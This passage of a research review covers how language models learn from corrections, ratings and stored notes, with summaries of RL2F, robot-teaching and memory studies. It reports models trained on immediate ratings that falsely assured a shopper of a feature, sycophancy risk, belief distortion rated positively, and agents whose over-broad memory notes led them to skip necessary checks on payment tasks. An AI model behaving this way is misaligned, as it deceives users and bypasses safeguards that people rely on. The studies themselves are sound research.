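4. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns, and 0 if it does not.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make successful conversations more likely.

The same model can be both teacher and student, because the teacher only has to be given information the student lacks. This makes the method easy to apply, since any problem with a known solution can be used for training.

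A companion study from the same group, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, spells out how such an update can work. The student has several conversations about the same problem, and the algorithm compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A is called the advantage. Suppose one of four conversations succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful conversation gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the student's messages more probable in the successful conversation and less probable in the other three.

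The reward applies to the whole conversation, so even a wrong first attempt becomes more likely if the student later solves the problem. The method doesn't identify which replies used a hint well, and relies on those replies appearing more often in successful conversations. Hints also produce more successes to reinforce, since a student that would never solve a problem alone may sometimes solve it with hints.

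### What the training improved

Klissarov and colleagues compared RL2F with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model gets one attempt at each problem and no feedback. They first trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, on competition mathematics. RL2F, ordinary reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions all improved its first answers by about the same amount. But the RL2F model's lead over the others grew with each round of feedback, so it had become better at using corrections as well as at mathematics.

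They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering, on a private set of harder mathematics problems. With a teacher's help, the trained model nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. The next table shows how it did with a teacher on three kinds of task absent from its training. Linguini is a set of puzzles about language.

| Task | Original model | One-attempt training | RL2F |
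|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain from RL2F was 7 points, but two thirds of it came from Linguini, and the gains in abstract puzzles and programming were modest. Still, ordinary training on the same subject, mathematics, brought almost no gain, so the model seems to have learned something from practice with feedback that it did not learn from mathematics alone.

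The researchers also tried the model on ten interactive tasks without a teacher, including Poker, Wordle and maze navigation. RL2F beat both the original model and ordinary training on seven of them, and its average score was about 5 points higher than the original model's. The maze score rose from 75% to 87.5%, while code editing got slightly worse. Gains were small on the two tasks most like a conversation with a user. The score for drawing out somebody's preferences rose from 29.3% to 32.5%, and the score for recommending films hardly changed.

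One example suggests what the training changed. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong formula for the long-run behaviour of an equation. When the teacher identified the faulty assumption, the model defended its formula and repeated it. After a second, more detailed correction, it gave the same formula again with no visible reasoning. The trained model began with the same wrong formula but tried something new after each hint and reached the right answer on its third attempt. Klissarov and colleagues call this readiness to change "in-context plasticity". They show only a few such conversations, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain this plasticity explains.

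Practice with a teacher can also make a model less likely to answer too early. Cook and colleagues trained models only on complete problems, then tested them on problems revealed in pieces. The trained models did better, made fewer premature attempts and asked for missing information more often. They asked even more often if they were first fine-tuned on conversations in which the researchers had replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with useful questions, most often near the start. This is further evidence that training can reduce the problem Liu and colleagues describe, even if it cannot remove it.

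Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's criticism without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise its own attempt and try again. Surprisingly, it did better this way than with a teacher that had the solution. If this result holds more widely, training models with corrections could reduce the number of corrections users have to make.

All this training took place in an unusually favourable setting. The teacher was a model that had the solution and whose role was to help the student find it, and a program could check every answer. Real users are often vague and sometimes wrong, and many of their requests have no checkable answer. Checkable tasks are still useful for research, because models can be poor judges of corrections. In the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model judged pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed a real user's complaint.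 It preferred that one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

Training a model to use feedback also risks teaching it to change its answer whenever someone objects. During RL2F, the objections came from a teacher with the solution, so taking them seriously usually helped. A user who is wrong may object in much the same way. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their method could encourage sycophancy, but they did not test for it. RL2F trains the model to use corrections better, whereas methods such as self-distillation try to put the content of a correction into the weights.

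### People teaching robots by chat

An earlier Google DeepMind study used real people and trained the model on what they had taught it. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people with no expertise in robotics to teach robots by typing messages. The study covered 78 tasks and five types of robot, including a robot dog, a pair of arms and an arm with a three-fingered hand. Google's PaLM 2 turned each message into code that described the desired movement, and the user watched a simulated robot carry it out.

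When the robot did the wrong thing, the user explained what to change in ordinary language, without commenting on the code. Users rated each response as good or bad and marked the session as a success or failure at the end. The feedback changed the robot's behaviour during the session, and the saved session later became training data. The researchers describe this as fast adaptation by day and slow adaptation by night.

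They had 299 successful sessions for training and used a model to produce reworded versions of the users' messages. Their main method, Language Model Predictive Control, trained PaLM 2 to predict the rest of a session from its beginning, including what the user would say next. After each message from a new user, the model generated eight possible continuations of the session. The software chose the one that reached success in the fewest turns and used its first piece of code.

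This method borrows from a standard technique in robotics, in which a controller simulates several courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, and then plans again. Here, the method simulates conversations. If the user's instruction is ambiguous, it chooses code that would probably need one more correction over code that would probably need three.

Some users were much better teachers than others. The researchers scored each user by success rate, giving more credit for difficult tasks, and labeled the sessions of the top quarter "top-user". Once the model was in use, the software applied that label to every user, so the model predicted sessions as if a skilled teacher were typing. Without the labels, success on unseen tasks was 10.5 points lower. Training only on the top users' sessions lowered success even further, because those users had covered only 11 of the training tasks.

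For comparison, the researchers trained another version to skip the intermediate steps and predict the final, successful code. Users then taught all the versions without knowing which one they were teaching. The results below are for tasks not seen in training, and the fourth row follows from the first two.

| | Original PaLM 2 | Trained to predict the final code | Trained to predict whole sessions |
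|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first instruction | 17.5% | 41.7% | 34.8% |
| Success after one or more corrections | 21.9% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Total success | 39.4% | 59.4% | 66.3% |
| Share of first-try failures later put right | 27% | 31% | 48% |
| Average messages in a successful session | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Predicting whole sessions raised success on unseen tasks by 26.9 percentage points. The average length of a successful session also fell from 2.4 user messages to 1.9. Liang and colleagues call these messages corrections, although the count includes the first instruction.

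The table shows why the two aims need separate measures. The version that went straight to the final code needed the fewest messages, mainly because it was so often right the first time. When it was wrong, corrections helped it only slightly more than they helped the original. The version that learned from whole sessions was right the first time less often, but it recovered from almost half of its first failures. Liang and colleagues suggest using one model to answer the first instruction and the other to handle corrections.

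The improvement carried over to types of robot left out of training, where predicting whole sessions raised success by 31.5 points. In a small trial with real robots, average success on eight tasks rose from 54% to 75%, although successful sessions were no shorter. The study used PaLM 2, which is now an old model, and users decided whether a robot had succeeded. But it usefully complements RL2F because the users were people pursuing a goal and reacting to what they saw.

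Teaching the models by day and training them by night stopped helping after one round. When the researchers trained again, adding users' sessions with the improved models, success on unseen tasks fell by 1.9 points. They suspected the new sessions were too similar to the old ones for the model to learn anything more from them.

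## What information does each kind of feedback carry?

The robots' model stopped improving after one round of training, perhaps because the new sessions repeated what it had already learned. Feedback carries information only to the extent that the model could not have predicted it. Information is usually measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so feedback that picks out one of N such possibilities carries log₂ N bits.

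### How many bits?

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if each answer was equally likely to be chosen. If raters prefer the first answer nine times out of ten, one rater's choice carries 0.47 bit on average.

Mistakes reduce the amount further. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and raters pick the wrong one with probability e, a choice carries this many bits:

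1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If e is 27%, each choice carries only 0.16 bit, so a developer would need at least six or seven such choices to match one reliable choice. The 27% is an assumption, although under the Bradley-Terry formula raters also prefer the lower-scoring of two answers 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time too, but their individual error rates may have been lower. Two people who each make independent mistakes in 16% of cases will disagree in 27%, and their choices carry about 0.36 bit each.

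A full ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The six pairs it yields for training also carry at most 4.6 bits in total, rather than six, because some follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers likewise carry at most 18.5 bits.

A correction can carry much more information than a reply that only says the answer is wrong. Suppose a user wants one particular setting out of 1,000 that are equally likely. Naming it conveys log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Replying "that's wrong" to one failed guess rules out only that setting, which conveys about 0.0014 bits. Real corrections usually carry less than 10 bits would suggest, because some alternatives start out more likely than others.

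### Why bits received are not bits learned

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows how the difficulty of learning depends on the feedback. One example is a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of steps. The table applies this example to five steps with ten options each, or 100,000 possible sequences. The middle column gives the average information from feedback on a first random attempt.

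| Feedback | Information | Attempts needed, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | 0.0002 bit | About 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 0.5 bit | About 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | 3.7 bits | About 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | 16.6 bits | 1 |

A verdict on the whole sequence could carry one bit of information, but here it is nearly always "wrong", so it carries almost none. Feedback that locates the first mistake carries only half a bit, yet it lets the learner work out one step at a time instead of searching all combinations of steps.

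The learner gets these benefits only if it can interpret the feedback, the true explanation is among those it considers, and the feedback on average fits the true explanation at least as well as any other. Even then, a model can use the feedback poorly. Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play Battleship and Minesweeper with feedback in words. It did better when their algorithm made it propose several explanations that fitted the feedback and score possible moves against them than when it followed a single line of reasoning.

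Training can waste information too. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that every token provides a learning signal in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and receive one number, often just success or failure. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for its training software, estimates that the standard algorithms get roughly one bit of information from each attempt. *STRIDE* (2026) adds that attempts with quite different errors can receive the same score, so the score cannot show where or why an attempt failed.

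Reinforcement learning nevertheless works, which the 2026 post treats as a puzzle. This is probably partly because a trained model already has many skills and needs little information to choose between them. Feedback that carries few bits can also change behaviour a lot, because bits measure only how much uncertainty the feedback removes. For example, a model that can already write a bare "YES" may need only a few judgements to learn to keep to the format a user asks for, and that change could affect millions of answers.

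A detailed correction can carry a lot of information that applies only to one case. A user who asks for a Friday deadline in a letter supplies several bits, but most of them concern only that letter. A model would get worse if it learned from this correction to put "Friday" in everybody's letters.

### From verdicts to demonstrations

The subject of the information matters more than its amount. One example is the user whose heating is broken and who wants an email to the landlord.

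| Kind of feedback | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "This is no good." | What is wrong, and what would be better |
| Comparison | "The second draft is better." | Why, by how much, and whether either draft will do |
| Diagnosis | "It's far too meek." | What to write instead |
| Correction | "Mention that this is my fourth email." | Whether the rest is acceptable |
| Edit | The user deletes an apology from the draft | The reason for the change |
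| Demonstration | The user writes the whole email | Which features matter and which are accidental |

People often combine several kinds of feedback in one message. "Too long, cut the second paragraph" contains a verdict, a diagnosis and a correction. A developer who records only a thumbs-down keeps just the verdict, which is the least useful of the three.

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that comparisons omit how strong a preference is and the reasons for it. The survey classes an edit as a special kind of comparison, between the original text and the revised one. Comparing the whole texts shows which version the user prefers, but not which of several changes mattered.

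One way to learn the reasons behind a choice is to ask the person who made it. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, then see plain-language statements of what the model would infer from their choice, and can confirm or edit each one. Someone who chose the shorter of two emails because it was firmer could correct the inference that they like short emails before it affected anything else.

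Researchers now classify feedback by more than its form. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) distinguishes evaluation, correction, guidance (instructions, critiques and demonstrations) and implicit feedback. It also separates judgements of a whole output from comments on its parts. Comments on parts are more precise but can require more work from the user. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds two criteria, how involved the person is and how explicit the feedback is.

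### Feedback as a choice

These kinds of feedback look very different, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argued that a single model can describe many of them. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, some of which nobody has spelled out. Each option stands for some behaviour of the machine, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour they value most:

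P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

- P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c.
- r(c) is how much they value the behaviour that c stands for.
- The sum runs over every option c′ in the set.
- β measures how reliably they choose what they value. At 0 they choose at random, and a large β means that they almost always choose the best option.

With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula from reward modelling. A demonstration fits the same formula with a much larger set of options: everything the person could have demonstrated. Demonstrations can convey so much partly because the person has in effect rejected all the alternatives.

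Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes and prefers the one around the rug, the robot learns that the rug is worth avoiding but nothing about the destination, because both routes end in the same place. A demonstration of the best route also shows that the destination matters, since the person could have walked somewhere else.

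What a person could have said instead also affects what their words mean. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving, but it should take into account that someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, "be concise" after a long explanation probably isn't a request for an empty answer.

Punishment is harder to interpret. Earlier experiments found that people reward a robot when it does better than they expected and punish it when it does worse. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. If this holds for chatbots, a thumbs-down means that the user expected a better answer, but it doesn't show what that answer was. Two users may rate the same email differently because one of them is used to a better model.

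The choice of feedback can itself be informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that the robot was about to do something seriously wrong. A user who rewrites a model's email from scratch instead of asking for a change may have found little in it worth keeping.

No kind of feedback is always the most informative. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about what people wanted, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) constructs a simple environment in which changing a few settings reverses which of the two is more informative. The developer also has to guess which options a person was considering, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

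### Feedback in ordinary chats

Users rarely give demonstrations or rank drafts. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for unsolicited feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 models. They defined five categories of feedback, and one of them read the first 300 conversations that had more than one exchange. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

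| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and helps to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Confirms that the answer was good | "Thank you!" | 9 |

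Deciding what counts as feedback takes judgement. A second person checked 68 of the conversations and agreed reasonably well with the first about where feedback occurred (kappa = 0.65). When both saw feedback in the same place, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Users both pointed out an error and gave information about fixing it in only 18 of the 101 cases. A rephrased request can also contain a correction, but a developer has to compare it with the original to find it. Users said little when they were happy, which makes sense because a complaint is more likely than thanks to get them a better answer.

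The researchers then used another model, Mixtral-8x7B, to search for feedback automatically. They gave it the five definitions and asked it to copy out each relevant passage and name its category. In the conversations they had checked by hand, it marked 134 passages. Of these, 58 (43%) matched real cases, and they covered 58% of the real cases in those conversations. The model named the right category for only 38 of the 58, but it never confused praise with a complaint.

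Some of Mixtral's mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the model worked, got a general description, and then asked whether they could make such a model on their own computer. Mixtral classified this as a request for something missing, while the researchers considered it a new question. The definitions did help, though. Without them, when the researchers asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched a real case.

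Searching the whole collection produced 173,859 examples from 115,312 conversations. If the search was as accurate there as in the sample, roughly 75,000 were real feedback. Complaints and requests outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1.

Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset called WildFeedback, in which only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contain any. This differs from the 77 in 223 partly because of which conversations researchers count. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out conversations with a single exchange, since these can't contain a reaction to an answer. The conversations in which Mixtral found feedback make up about 12% of the full million in their collection.

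To test whether the examples were useful, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge then compared each model's answers with those of the same model without this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time, listed from the smallest model (1.4 billion weights) to the largest (7 billion). Two models used as automatic judges also chose the fine-tuned version of the largest model, but they mostly chose the versions of the two smaller models without fine-tuning. The researchers blamed this result on the automatic judges.

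The untrained models in these comparisons had never learned to chat, so they were easy to beat. To isolate the effect of praise, the models were also trained on the same number of answers picked at random from the conversations. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the largest model to its untrained version 75% of the time after training on random answers and 78% after training on praised ones. With the two other judges, praised answers raised the rate by 6 and 4 points over random ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of chat, and the praise added only a little.

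The researchers next added answers that users had criticised, using a training method that accepts single answers marked good or bad. The win rate rose by another 1 to 4 points, depending on the judge. "No, I wanted the total for March" and "That's incorrect" both became a bad mark for the previous answer, so the experiment discarded most of the information that distinguishes corrections from verdicts. The experiment shows that ordinary chats contain a usable signal, though whether that signal is clean enough to rely on remains disputed. It doesn't measure how much a model could learn from the corrections themselves.

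### What users and raters know

The user who wants the email knows its purpose, which a rater has to guess, and may later see whether the landlord fixes the heating. But the user may be unable to explain what is wrong with a draft, or may not have read it carefully.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots, 11 of whom regularly used them for complex tasks. Several said they knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. Their feedback was often as vague as "improve the flow". One person said that when a model got something wrong, "explaining why is hard", and another found it difficult to describe where parts of a chart should go.

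Users also skipped checks. One participant looked only at the general structure of an answer and called this "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied the text without thinking about feedback. A third sometimes held back because they were also learning from the model's answer. So although users know the purpose of a task better than raters do, they may not be better at judging whether an answer is true.

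A better interface can improve some of this. The same researchers built a chatbot with six aids for giving feedback and had 20 people use both it and ordinary ChatGPT. With the aids, people gave feedback more often, and the feedback was of higher quality.

Even clear, well-informed feedback may apply to only one person. The user with the broken heating wants a firm email because the landlord ignored three polite ones. Someone raising the problem for the first time would probably do better with a polite request. If the user says "make it firmer" without mentioning the earlier emails, the conversation contains the preference but not the reason for it.

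Raters can partly avoid this problem, because their guidelines are to judge for users in general and several raters can judge the same answer. But their agreement is weak evidence if none of them knows the circumstances.

### What silence means

Most users who get a bad answer don't explain the problem. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, earlier researchers marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report these figures but leave out the earlier work's category "ignore and continue", in which a user passes over an error. Nobody had marked the errors in the conversations they studied, so they couldn't tell users who ignored an error from users who were satisfied.

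The interviews by Sharma and colleagues show that users may give no feedback for several reasons. When a conversation went badly, people started a new chat, tried another company's model or did the work themselves. One said they would accept a poor reply and fix it by hand because this was faster than more prompting. In the service's records, that person could look like a satisfied customer. Some inexperienced users hadn't realised that they could give feedback.

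A small calculation shows how weak the evidence from silence can be. Suppose half of all answers are good, and that users say nothing after 95% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. These figures are invented, but they reflect the fact that people rarely thank a model and often don't complain. The chance that an answer was good, given that the user said nothing, is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

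compared with 50% before. A developer who counted every silence as approval would give a good mark to a large number of bad answers.

Silence can be informative when the person was watching and could easily have intervened. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption about a robot with an off switch, where doing nothing amounts to choosing to let it continue. A chatbot user's silence is weaker evidence, because they may have closed the window before reading the answer. Their next action is more informative. If they copy the code and return with a question about the following step, the code probably worked, though they may have repaired it first.

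### Judging before and after the consequences

A user who reads an answer carefully and rates it honestly may not yet know whether it was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with a simulated shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask a chatbot which of three products has it. The chatbot can see the full specifications.

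The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on judgements made right after the conversation, and another on judgements made after the customer had learned more about the purchase. A larger Llama model played the customer and made these judgements, and the outcomes were also simulated. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person rated the service, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

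| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on later judgements |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the result | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a purchase without the required feature scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

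The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either one. In one simulated conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate judgements said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The other chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions met the requirement.

The researchers' explanation is that a customer who gives an immediate rating has to predict how the purchase will turn out, based partly on what the chatbot has just said. Training can therefore raise the rating by making the chatbot more optimistic, whether or not its advice improves. A later rating depends on the outcome, which the chatbot's words can't change. For the same reason, the method can work with simulated outcomes, as long as the simulation doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence.

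The study is good evidence that the timing of feedback can matter, but its setting made the effect easy to find. Customers couldn't see the specifications, each product either met the requirement or didn't, and customers found out which within minutes. With many answers from a language model, the user has no similar moment of finding out whether the answer was good.

Real ratings suggest that users may approve of conversations that mislead them when they don't learn the truth. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A program flagged those in which the model might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

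Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that users had already acted against their own values. In a related analysis, some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one protested that "it wasn't me". But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, ratings were above average, presumably because they hadn't discovered that it was false.

This evidence is limited because the program often used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, so low ratings in those conversations are to be expected. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Still, the contrast fits the shopping experiment, since people can only rate an answer lower for consequences they have noticed.

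Later judgement can mislead because the outcome depends on more than the answer. The landlord might repair the heating because a neighbour complained, or ignore an excellent email because he is on holiday. A developer would need many cases to separate the effect of good writing from luck. Programmers can often run code and report the result in the same chat, but a tenant may wait weeks for a repair and then have no reason to return to the conversation.

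## Should a correction be kept in the context, in a memory or in the weights?

Suppose the tenant told the model in the spring to write firmly, since the landlord had ignored three polite emails. Six months later, the heating fails again and the tenant returns. Whether that correction still helps depends on where the software stored it. It may be in the old conversation's context, in a note that the product can look up, or in the weights, if the model was trained on it.

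### Three places

A correction typed into a conversation lasts until the conversation ends or the software drops or shortens that text. The user can revise it with another message, but the old one stays in the conversation above the new one. The model also uses some computation to reread the correction each time it answers.

In an external memory, the model or another program keeps notes such as "wants firm emails to the landlord". In later conversations the software either loads the notes automatically or searches for those that resemble the new request. People can read, edit and delete the notes, so a correction is easiest to inspect here. But some systems merge similar notes or derive general rules from them, so fully deleting a correction means removing it from the merged notes and rules too.

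A developer puts a correction into the weights by training. Many developers leave the model's own weights fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside them. An adapter can serve one user, one company or everybody. It doesn't have to be searched for relevant corrections, because it affects every answer while it is attached. Removing a whole adapter is easy, but removing one correction is hard because it is usually mixed up with everything else the adapter learned. *From Volume to Value* (2026) notes that personal adapters have to be stored, matched to the right user and maintained, and that collecting them centrally may raise privacy concerns.

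| | Context | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a correction get in? | The user types it | Software writes a note | The developer trains on it |
| When does it reach a later answer? | Always, within the conversation | When the software loads it or a search finds it | Always, while those weights are in use |
| How can people revise it? | Send another message | Edit the note | Train again |
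| How can people delete it? | Edit or leave the conversation | Delete the note and anything derived from it | Remove the adapter or restore older weights, losing other lessons too |
| What does it cost? | Rereading at every answer | Writing, searching and upkeep | Training, testing and, for personal adapters, a copy per user |
| How does it usually fail? | Overflow | The wrong note, or one that is too broad | Forgetting, and changes to unrelated answers |

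### Notes that reach too far

When a model saves a user's instruction as a note, it can make the instruction too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models small programming tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note for later. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", with deletions as an example. On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 such notes were broader than the user's instruction.

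The researchers then loaded the notes into new conversations with much higher stakes, such as changes to payments. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. Loading the original conversation instead of a note usually lowered the rate, but only to between 10% and 60%. An accurate record isn't enough, because a model can apply it too widely.

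Every note in that study loaded automatically, so a good search might have left out the irrelevant ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, tested the effect of limiting when a note is loaded, using program repair tasks. A model wrote a short instruction after working on one kind of bug. The researchers supplied it either for every later task or only for bugs of the same kind, and kept everything else fixed. The average score was 0.713 when the instruction was supplied for every task, 0.816 when it was limited to the same kind of bug, and 0.775 when the model stored nothing. An instruction that helped with one kind of bug therefore did more harm than good when it was supplied for all of them. The tasks came with labels giving the kind of bug, which users' requests don't have.

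The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that letting a memory grow without limit harms performance as errors spread through it. People also don't reliably prefer answers that draw on notes about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%.

### What training can damage

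Training a correction into the weights removes the need to find the right note, but it can unintentionally alter other abilities. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), training on a narrow body of text without mixing in general material is known to damage general abilities, including instruction following. Adapters absorb less new material than full fine-tuning but disturb the existing model less. *User as Engram* (2026) argues that even an adapter does harm when it stores a user's facts, because the same weights also affect how the model reasons. It proposes storing each user's facts in a small, local edit and the skill of reasoning with them in a shared model.

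Facts that change are especially awkward to train into the weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, updated Qwen3-8B with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. With one method, which held the model close to its own earlier answers during training, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better, and the model learned some new facts without a matching loss of old ones.

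Corrections stored as text can also be lost if software keeps rewriting that text. One method in the study repeatedly revised the model's written instructions without changing its weights. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. Separate notes should be less prone to this, since a new note needn't replace an old one.

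### Context and weights on the same tasks

Researchers have mostly studied context and training separately, with different tasks, which makes the gains hard to compare. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same tasks in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They used Qwen3.5-9B as an agent that took actions, such as running commands, and saw the results. The 109 tasks came from four settings: 22 bugs in one code library, 21 jobs with files in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory and 44 faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks within a setting had a lot in common, such as the layout of the code, so experience with one could help with the next.

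The agent worked on the tasks one at a time and made 16 separate attempts at each. Only these attempts counted towards its score. A program then graded them and returned brief feedback, such as how many tests had passed. The agent could learn from this feedback and from further attempts before moving to the next task. The researchers ran each setting with five random task orders.

The agent learned through context by reading complete records of earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens, before each new task. The researchers tried keeping failures as well as successes, and keeping only successes. When space ran out, they either dropped the oldest records or stopped adding new ones. The agent learned through weights by training an adapter with reinforcement learning. The table uses the context policy with the best average, which kept only successes and stopped adding records when the context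 was full.

| Setting | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Files and apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

Using context raised the average by about 21 points, and updating the weights raised it by about 8. Using both raised it only 2 points more than context alone and did better in 13 or 14 of the 20 combinations of setting and order, so the extra gain is uncertain. The kind of training also mattered. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own predictions after seeing extra information, lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone and had mixed effects when combined with context.

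With the records, the agent didn't have to look up the same things again, but it also became more likely to skip checks. In one task it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt with records alone, it requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and finished immediately. In an attempt with both records and training, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and reviewed all three requests before finishing. Training restored such checks in all four settings, although the study doesn't establish that the checks caused the higher scores.

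The context overflowed quickly. When the agent kept a record from every round and dropped the oldest to make room, it reached the last code task with records of only about 6 of the 21 earlier tasks. Weights can keep some of what the context loses. On code tasks it had already seen, one trained agent solved 43.8% with its adapter and records, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the records alone. But in the setting with files and apps, the adapter without the records did worse than the original model.

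These results come from one small model and short series of tasks, and longer series might favour training. The feedback also came from a program that seldom explained what to do instead, while a user's correction can include that explanation.

### An agent that learns only from notes

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, had an agent store short rules instead of changing its weights. The agent worked for a simulated bank and could search about 700 policy documents, while another model played the customer. The agent went through all 97 tasks four times.

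After each conversation, the agent wrote a "when this happens, do that" rule. In one version of the experiment, it received only a success or failure signal, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. In the other, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It later had to search for the rules itself and could mark each result as useful or not, which affected that rule's ranking in future searches. Other software merged duplicates and removed stale rules.

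| Mistral Large | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Solved out of the 84 tasks never solved without notes | 0 | 5 | 22 |
| Chance of solving a task again after solving it once | not applicable | 88% | 65% |

Corrections helped more than verdicts, as expected from the earlier comparison of their information. But verdicts led to steadier results, perhaps because the agent stored only solutions it had found itself. With notes from corrections, Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% on single attempts.

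The researchers then froze each model's notes and gave them to the other. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above the 17.0% it had reached with its own notes, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep its notes, which is an advantage over an adapter. An adapter trained for Mistral would be useless to Claude because it consists of changes to one particular model.

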